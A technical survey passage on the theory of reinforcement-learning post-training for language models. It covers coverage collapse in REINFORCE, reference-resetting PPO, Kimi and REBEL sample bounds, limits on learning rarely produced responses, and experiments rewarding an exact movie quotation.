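Most of the guarantees in this section assume that the algorithm solves each optimisation problem exactly, which is a strong assumption for XPO. With policies whose scores are linear in known features, the DPO loss is convex, but XPO's added term can make the objective non-convex. The objective is still convex when β is large compared with the reward range, but Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β falls. As β approaches zero, it approaches the optimistic objectives from earlier theory, which are intractable in general. The assumption is therefore hardest to satisfy at small β, where the guarantee is most valuable.

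Greedy sampling has an easier fitting problem, which is convex when the reward is linear, but it still has to sample from the exact KL-penalised solution. One way is to draw responses from the reference policy and accept each with probability exp((r − 1)/β), but this can take up to exp(1/β) draws per accepted response, or about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

For language models, developers replace these exact solutions with gradient training. XPO's proof would still hold with a small optimisation error, because it only requires the chosen policy to score nearly as well on the objective as the best policy. But nobody can currently verify this for a large network, since the best policy's score is unknown. These theorems therefore bound how much feedback is enough if training succeeds, but they don't prove that gradient training will succeed.

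## REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO started from a capable base model

In practice, developers run REINFORCE, PPO or GRPO from a base model that already writes good responses some of the time. Huang and colleagues study this setting when the reward is already known. They look for algorithms that need a number of samples and gradient steps polynomial in 1/ε, in the complexity of the policy class, and in a measure of the base model's quality.

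### Response coverage and best-of-N

The measure is response coverage. For a policy π, it is

C(π) = E[ 1 / π(best responses | x) ],

where the average runs over prompts x, and the best responses are those with the highest reward. One divided by a probability is the average number of draws it takes to see a best response, so a lower figure is better. Hard prompts dominate the average. If a model gives a best response half the time on half the prompts and 1 per cent of the time on the rest, its coverage is 51, even though about a quarter of its responses are best ones.

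Response coverage also determines how well best-of-N sampling works. If the base model's coverage is C_base, the chance that none of the N responses is a best one is at most C_base/N, so about C_base/ε draws per prompt keep the failure rate below ε. But the model has to generate all those draws every time someone uses it, so a developer would rather train it to give a best response on the first draw.

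It seems reasonable to expect training to need a similar number of samples. Huang and colleagues call an algorithm coverage-preserving if it meets their polynomial limits. REINFORCE can fail to meet them because it samples responses from the policy being trained, whose coverage can become far worse than the base model's.

### How REINFORCE loses the best response

The example behind their lower bound has a single prompt. For ε = 0.01, it looks like this:

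| Response | Reward | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1/3 |
| 100 others | 0 | 1/200 each |

The base model's coverage is 6, so 26 draws have a 99 per cent chance of including response 1.

With a separate parameter for each response, the exact gradient changes a response's score by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average reward is 0.49 at the start, so the score of response 1 rises at a rate of 0.085 and the score of response 2 at 0.16. Response 2 gains faster only because the policy produces it more often. The bad responses are each so rare that their scores hardly move. They lose probability mainly because the score of response 2 is rising, which under the softmax rule takes probability from every other response, including response 1.

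In a simplified version, the bad responses' scores never move and response 2 also earns exactly 1. Let p and q be the probabilities of responses 1 and 2, and b the total probability of the bad ones. With very small gradient steps, b/p and b/q both fall at the rate b², so b/p − b/q stays at its initial value, 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Once b is small and q is close to 1, p is therefore about two thirds of b, which means the probability of the best response falls at the same rate as that of the bad ones.

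| Bad responses, b | Response 1, p | Response 2, q | Average reward | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.49 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.131 | 0.619 | 0.73 | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.838 | 0.87 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.0066 | 0.983 | 0.96 | 151 |
| 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 1,501 |

The average reward in the table uses the original 0.97 for response 2. It rises all the way down, so a developer watching the reward would see nothing wrong. (In the original problem p falls slightly more slowly, because response 1 does earn more.)

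Recovery is slow. If only two responses matter and their rewards differ by g, the better one needs about 1/(2gp) steps of size 1 to recover from a small probability p. Starting from the probability in the last row, that is about 25,000 steps.

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. They prove that for every ε up to 1/64 there is a problem of this kind, with an initial coverage of 6, in which REINFORCE with exact gradients and a learning rate α of at most 0.2 needs at least

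(2/(315α)) · exp(1/(16ε))

steps to come within ε of the best reward and stay there. Earlier exponential bounds relied on long chains of states or on sampling noise, and this one needs neither.

At ε = 0.001 and α = 0.2, the bound is about 4 × 10²⁵ steps. But response 2 is only 3ε worse than response 1, so a policy stuck on it already earns 0.997. The theorem is about how long it takes to gain the last fraction of a per cent. Larger gaps cause shorter delays, and the experiment described below has a gap of 0.2.

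### Why a penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent it

A KL penalty towards the base model may not protect response 1, because the penalty has to be weak for the best penalised policy to be good enough.

Coming within 0.01 of the best reward requires p to be at least two thirds, because every other response has a reward at least 0.03 lower. Response 1 must then be at least twice as likely as response 2, but under the base model it is half as likely. The exact penalised solution multiplies the odds of response 1 against response 2 by exp(0.03/β), which must therefore be at least 4. So β can be at most 0.03/log 4, or about 0.022.

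A penalty this weak has little effect until response 1 has already become very unlikely. In the last row of the table, it would widen the effective gap between responses 1 and 2 from 0.03 to about 0.17, but the gradient for response 1 is still multiplied by that response's probability, 0.0007, so it remains small.

The penalty does help somewhat, since its pull gets stronger as p falls. The lower bound with a penalty is correspondingly weaker:

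exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630α√ε).

The bound holds for every positive β. During the collapse, the coverage reaches at least exp(1/(4√ε))/7. For α = 0.2, the bound guarantees nothing at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.001 it gives a coverage of about 390 and a step count of about 680, and at ε = 0.0001 these rise to 10¹⁰ and 6 × 10¹⁰. With a penalty, this exponential growth becomes severe only at accuracies that few developers would care about.

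### Moving the reference

The remedy is to use a strong penalty and keep moving the reference policy. Huang and colleagues call the general scheme approximate policy mirror descent. Each round has two steps:

1. Make the latest policy π_t the new reference.
2. Train the next policy to approximately maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_t).

The exact solution of step 2 is an NPG update with a step size of 1/β. After t exact rounds, the policy solves a single penalised problem with the base model as reference and a coefficient of β/t. Moving the reference therefore doesn't change the final policy under exact training, but it replaces one difficult optimisation problem with many easier ones and reaches that policy along a better path.

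In the example with β = 1, one exact round raises the probability of response 1 from 0.17 to 0.25. After ten rounds it is 0.40, and after 47 rounds it passes two thirds. It never falls, because every update multiplies the probability of the best response by the largest factor.

The convergence rate has a short proof. For a fixed prompt, let η = 1/β, let r* be the highest reward, and let J_t and p_t be the policy's average reward and its probability of giving a best response after t rounds.

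1. The update multiplies a best response by exp(ηr*)/Z_t, where Z_t normalises the probabilities. So log(p_{t+1}/p_t) = ηr* − log Z_t.
2. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one works out as ηJ_{t+1} − log Z_t. A divergence is never negative, so log Z_t is at most ηJ_{t+1}.
3. Together these give η(r* − J_{t+1}) ≤ log(p_{t+1}/p_t).
4. Adding this up over t rounds, the right-hand side collapses to log(p_t/p_0), which is at most log(1/p_0).

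The average reward never falls, so the last shortfall is no larger than the average one. It is therefore at most log(1/p_0)/(ηt). Averaging over prompts, and using the fact that an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, gives

J* − J(π_t) ≤ log(C_base) / (ηt).

In the example, this guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 after 180 rounds, though it actually takes only 47. Because of the logarithm, a base model with a coverage of a million needs only twice as many exact rounds as one with a coverage of a thousand.

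### How accurately each round must be solved

Gradient training only approximates the exact solution, and errors from one round carry over to the next. The central theorem of Huang and colleagues says how much error T rounds can tolerate. If each new policy's KL divergence from the exact solution of its round is at most

1 / (64 · C_base · T² · log(eT)),

then the final shortfall is at most log(2C_base)/(ηT), almost the same as for exact updates. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did.

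The tolerance has to be small because dropping a rare response adds little to the divergence. If a policy drops a response of probability p and keeps everything else in proportion, the divergence is only about p. An error of size k in one round can lower √p by at most √k, so over T rounds √p falls by at most T√k. This total has to stay well below the initial value of √p, which requires k to be of order 1/(C_base·T²). That is the theorem's tolerance apart from the logarithm.

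In the example with β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 249 rounds, each solved to within a divergence of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. With many prompts and the same coverage, the guarantee about best responses would hold for at least 80 per cent of the prompts.

The algorithm must take several gradient steps per round for the KL penalty to have any effect. At the start of a round the policy equals its reference, so the gradient of the penalty is zero. An algorithm that resets the reference after every gradient step is therefore just REINFORCE without a penalty, and the stronger lower bound applies to it. Huang and colleagues point out that developers commonly take only one to four steps per batch, often with a weak penalty or none.

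### PPO with and without clipping

PPO fits this scheme if its penalty refers to the policy that collected the current batch. In the version without clipping, each round draws N prompts and one response to each from π_t. It then takes K gradient steps on the batch average of

w · (r − β log w), with w = π(y|x)/π_t(y|x).

Here w is PPO's usual probability ratio. The algorithm uses raw rewards, without PPO's value network or GRPO's comparisons within groups.

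The guarantee covers softmax policies whose scores are linear in d fixed features, with a reward that is linear in the same features. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector. With β = B, and up to logarithms, the algorithm comes within ε of the best reward after

C_base · B³ / ε³

gradient steps, and it needs about d times as many samples. The number of rounds T is about B/ε, and each takes roughly C_base·T² gradient steps to reach the required tolerance, so the total is about C_base·T³.

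The strong penalty limits how much probabilities can change within a round. No response becomes more than e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely as under the reference, and none falls below 1/e⁴ (about a fiftieth) of its probability under the round's exact solution. These limits are loose, but they don't depend on ε. With a fixed reference and β of order ε, the corresponding limits would be exponential in 1/ε, which is loose enough to allow a collapse. In the example, B is about 1.4, so β is about 65 times the largest value that a fixed reference allows.

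The upper bound for PPO and the lower bounds for REINFORCE prove a separation between the two methods only at high accuracy (small ε). On the problems that are hard for REINFORCE, ignoring constants and logarithms, PPO's bound is smaller than REINFORCE's when ε is below about 0.003 if REINFORCE has no penalty, or about 0.00006 if it has one.

A small numerical experiment with exact gradients is more informative about moderate accuracy. Huang and colleagues gave the best response a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1/16, and the second-best response a reward of 0.8 and an initial probability of 1/3. REINFORCE with a fixed reference first reached an average reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. PPO without clipping took 2,911 steps when it reset the reference every 100 steps, and 520 when it reset every 10. They tried five intervals from 1 to 100 steps, and 10 was the fastest. Resets therefore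 made training up to 14 times as fast on this problem, which was chosen to make the collapse visible.

Schulman and colleagues introduced clipping in PPO as an alternative to a KL penalty. In this theory it does a different job. The clipped version has a guarantee of about

C_base · R³ · log|Π| / ε³

samples, where rewards lie between −R and R, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The class no longer has to be linear, but it must contain the exact solution of every round, and an optimiser must nearly maximise the clipped objective each time. The theorem doesn't bound how many gradient steps that takes. Clipping limits how much a few responses with very large ratios can distort the average over a batch, so the batch size doesn't depend on how large the ratios get.

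Clipping doesn't make the optimisation easier, and the corners it puts into the objective may make it harder. It also does little to stop a good response from losing probability, because the clipped and unclipped objectives are the same when a response with a positive reward becomes less likely. Clipping only limits how much the objective rises when such a response becomes more likely. For linear policies with a strong enough KL penalty, the probability ratios would stay inside the clipping range even without clipping. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is an open question, and it matters because successful recipes such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero clip without a KL penalty.

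In the theory, the clipping range depends on the penalty β. When β = R, ratios can vary between 0.14 and 7.4, which is wide enough that clipping never excludes the exact solution. PPO's usual clipping range of about 20 per cent would correspond to a β of around 11R.

### Kimi and REBEL

Another family of algorithms replaces the policy gradient on expected reward with least squares. These algorithms use the identity behind DPO, with π_t in place of the fixed reference:

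β log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) = r(x, y) − b(x),

where b(x) = β log E[exp(r/β)], averaged over responses from π_t. An algorithm can therefore fit the left side to the right on responses from π_t, with no importance ratios. The reference is built into the formula, so updating π_t resets it.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used losses of this kind. K2 replaces b(x) with the policy's average reward on the prompt, which is easy to estimate but slightly too low. In the two-response example, where A has reward 1 and probability 0.2, b is 0.295 at β = 1 and the average reward is 0.2. The error adds a loss term that keeps the new policy closer to the old one. Huang and colleagues control the error with a larger β, which requires more rounds, but the loss is convex for linear policies.

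The alternative, which K1.5 also considered, is to estimate b(x) itself from extra responses. This allows a smaller β and fewer gradient steps but requires more responses in total.

REBEL, a 2024 algorithm, avoids the problem by taking two responses to each prompt and fitting the difference between their rewards, so b(x) cancels. If the pair is A and B from the example, the loss is zero when the odds of A rise by a factor of e, from 0.25 to 0.68. A then has probability 0.40, the exact solution at β = 1. The original analysis of REBEL assumed that the sampling distribution had good coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that when both responses come from the current policy, the algorithm preserves the coverage it needs.

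The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on the permitted chance of failure.

| Algorithm | Gradient steps | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | C_base·B³/ε³ | d·C_base·B³/ε³ |
| PPO with clipping | No bound | log\|Π\|·C_base·R³/ε³ |
| Kimi, average reward | C_base^(5/4)·B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) | d·C_base^(5/4)·B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) |
| Kimi, estimated b(x) | C_base·B³/ε³ | d·C_base^(3/2)·B⁴/ε⁴ |
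| On-policy REBEL | C_base·B³/ε³ | C_base·B³/ε³ |

REBEL has the best bounds, partly because its loss is an exact quadratic in the parameters and each round's solution fits every sampled pair perfectly. This depends on rewards being exactly linear. If they were noisy or nonlinear, no policy would fit every pair, and REBEL's advantage over PPO might disappear.

### Neural networks, long responses and learned rewards

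The bounds on gradient steps require linear softmax policies, which amounts to training only the last layer of a language model. An earlier section gave a three-action example in which plain softmax gradient ascent could fail even though the rewards were linear in the features. PPO with resets reaches the best action in that example from any starting point. But nobody has proved a comparable result for networks whose features change during training.

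The theory also treats each response as a single action. If the probability of every token in a 100-token response rises by 5 per cent, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely, far outside the range that the clipped version allows. The proofs don't cover token-by-token clipping, which practical PPO usually uses, or tasks with many rounds of interaction.

For RLHF, the most important omission is reward-model error. The "best" responses are those the given reward ranks highest, so with a learned reward, an efficient algorithm will find the responses that the reward model overrates. Resets increase this risk. In the three-response example from the first section, the reward model wrongly scored C highest, and the exact solution at β = 0.5 had a true reward of 0.53. Resetting the reference and solving again at the same β lowers the true reward to 0.26, and a second reset lowers it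 to 0.05. Each round only keeps the policy close to the previous one, so over several rounds it can drift away from the responses that people judged.

New comparisons could counter this. DeepSeekMath, a 2024 training recipe, resets the reference model when it retrains the reward model, so the two stay roughly matched. A proof for that combination would have to bound both the optimisation error and the reward error on each new policy, but these theorems include only the optimisation error.

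### Responses the base model almost never writes

A coverage-preserving algorithm amplifies what the base model can already do, so it still needs a lot of training when the base model rarely gives a best response. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study how much of that training is unavoidable. In their setting, each prompt has one correct response of N tokens from a vocabulary of size k, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for anything else. The policy chooses each token by a linear softmax rule. They assume that some weight vector of length 1 scores every correct next token above the alternatives by at least a margin γ, provided the text so far is correct.

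Their algorithm first tries a response from the current policy. If that is wrong, it draws up to m more from an equal mixture of the base model and uniformly random text, stopping when it finds the correct one. It updates only on correct responses and omits importance ratios, so in effect it does supervised training on the correct responses it finds. Because the base model keeps supplying responses throughout training, the algorithm does not rely on the coverage of the policy being trained.

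On prompts where the base model gives the correct response with probability at least a, about (1/a + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries are enough to raise that probability to 1 − ε on average. For the error over all prompts, the relevant quantity is the likelihood quantile Q(ε). The correct response has probability below Q(ε) on at most about a fraction ε of prompts, so failing on all of them adds at most about ε to the error.

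Suppose the base model gives the correct response 10 per cent of the time on 95 per cent of prompts, and with probability 10⁻³⁰ on the rest. Training can easily reduce the error to 6 per cent, because 1/Q is 10, but cannot realistically reduce it to 4 per cent, because 1/Q rises to 10³⁰. Response coverage is 5 × 10²⁸ for both targets, so the quantile better indicates what training can achieve on a mixed set of prompts.

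Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that this dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. Any algorithm that can use the base model but gets a reward only for complete responses may need about 1/(Q(ε)γ²) reward queries. If the base model is no better than chance on too many prompts, this number becomes kᴺ/γ². For a response of 20 tokens with four options each, kᴺ is about a trillion.

Better pretraining doesn't easily solve this problem. On some problems, no pretraining method can make Q(ε) better than chance with fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples. With somewhat more examples, ordinary supervised training already reduces the error to about ε. In these worst cases, outcome rewards can't reduce the error much below its pretraining level without an exponential search. They can still make correct responses far more reliable on prompts where the base model sometimes succeeds.

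Measurements on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, look similar. On 500 mathematics problems, the estimated likelihood quantile was higher after post-training, except among the hardest problems, where it was zero both before and after. But with a limited number of samples, an estimate of zero could mean that success is either rare or impossible.

The barrier is much lower if a verifier checks the response after every token, which is a form of process reward. The base model then only has to produce the next correct token, and the algorithm can keep each one before moving on. In the worst case this takes about (Nk + 1/ε)/γ² queries. For 20 tokens with four options each, Nk is 80.

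### Experiments with rare targets

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly varied the initial probability of the rewarded response. They rewarded several small models for producing one exact movie quotation. They also fine-tuned one version of each model to produce the quotation more often and trained another to avoid it. The table gives the share of 10,000 responses that contained the quotation before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the complete quotation.

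| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The versions trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero. Comparing each model with its own fine-tuned version gives good evidence that the initial probability matters, since size and architecture are the same, but it doesn't establish a fixed threshold. A probability of 0.48 per cent still means about one success in 200 responses, and Qwen3-1.7B had improved twentyfold by the end, so more training or larger batches might have been enough. These experiments don't test coverage collapse, in which a model starts with good coverage and loses it.

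Clay and colleagues repeated the test on one problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model solved it in 3.9 per cent of 128 attempts before training and 10.2 per cent after training on correct final answers alone. Qwen2-7B had a slightly lower starting rate on the quotation, yet its training succeeded almost completely, so the starting rate can't be the only thing that matters.

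Partial credit raised success rates substantially. When another language model judged the reasoning and gave credit for each of five steps in a known solution, the success rate rose to 92.2 per cent. For the quotation, a reward based on the number of edits between the response and the target raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from 0.48 per cent to nearly 50 per cent.

Clay and colleagues conclude that training with a dense enough reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Their evidence is weaker for the most extreme cases. The two models that improved had started at 0.48 and 3.9 per cent, while the version trained to avoid the AIME answer still never solved the problem, although its average partial credit rose to about 0.6. Both dense rewards also required knowing the target text or the solution steps in advance, and neither is available for most requests to a language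 model.
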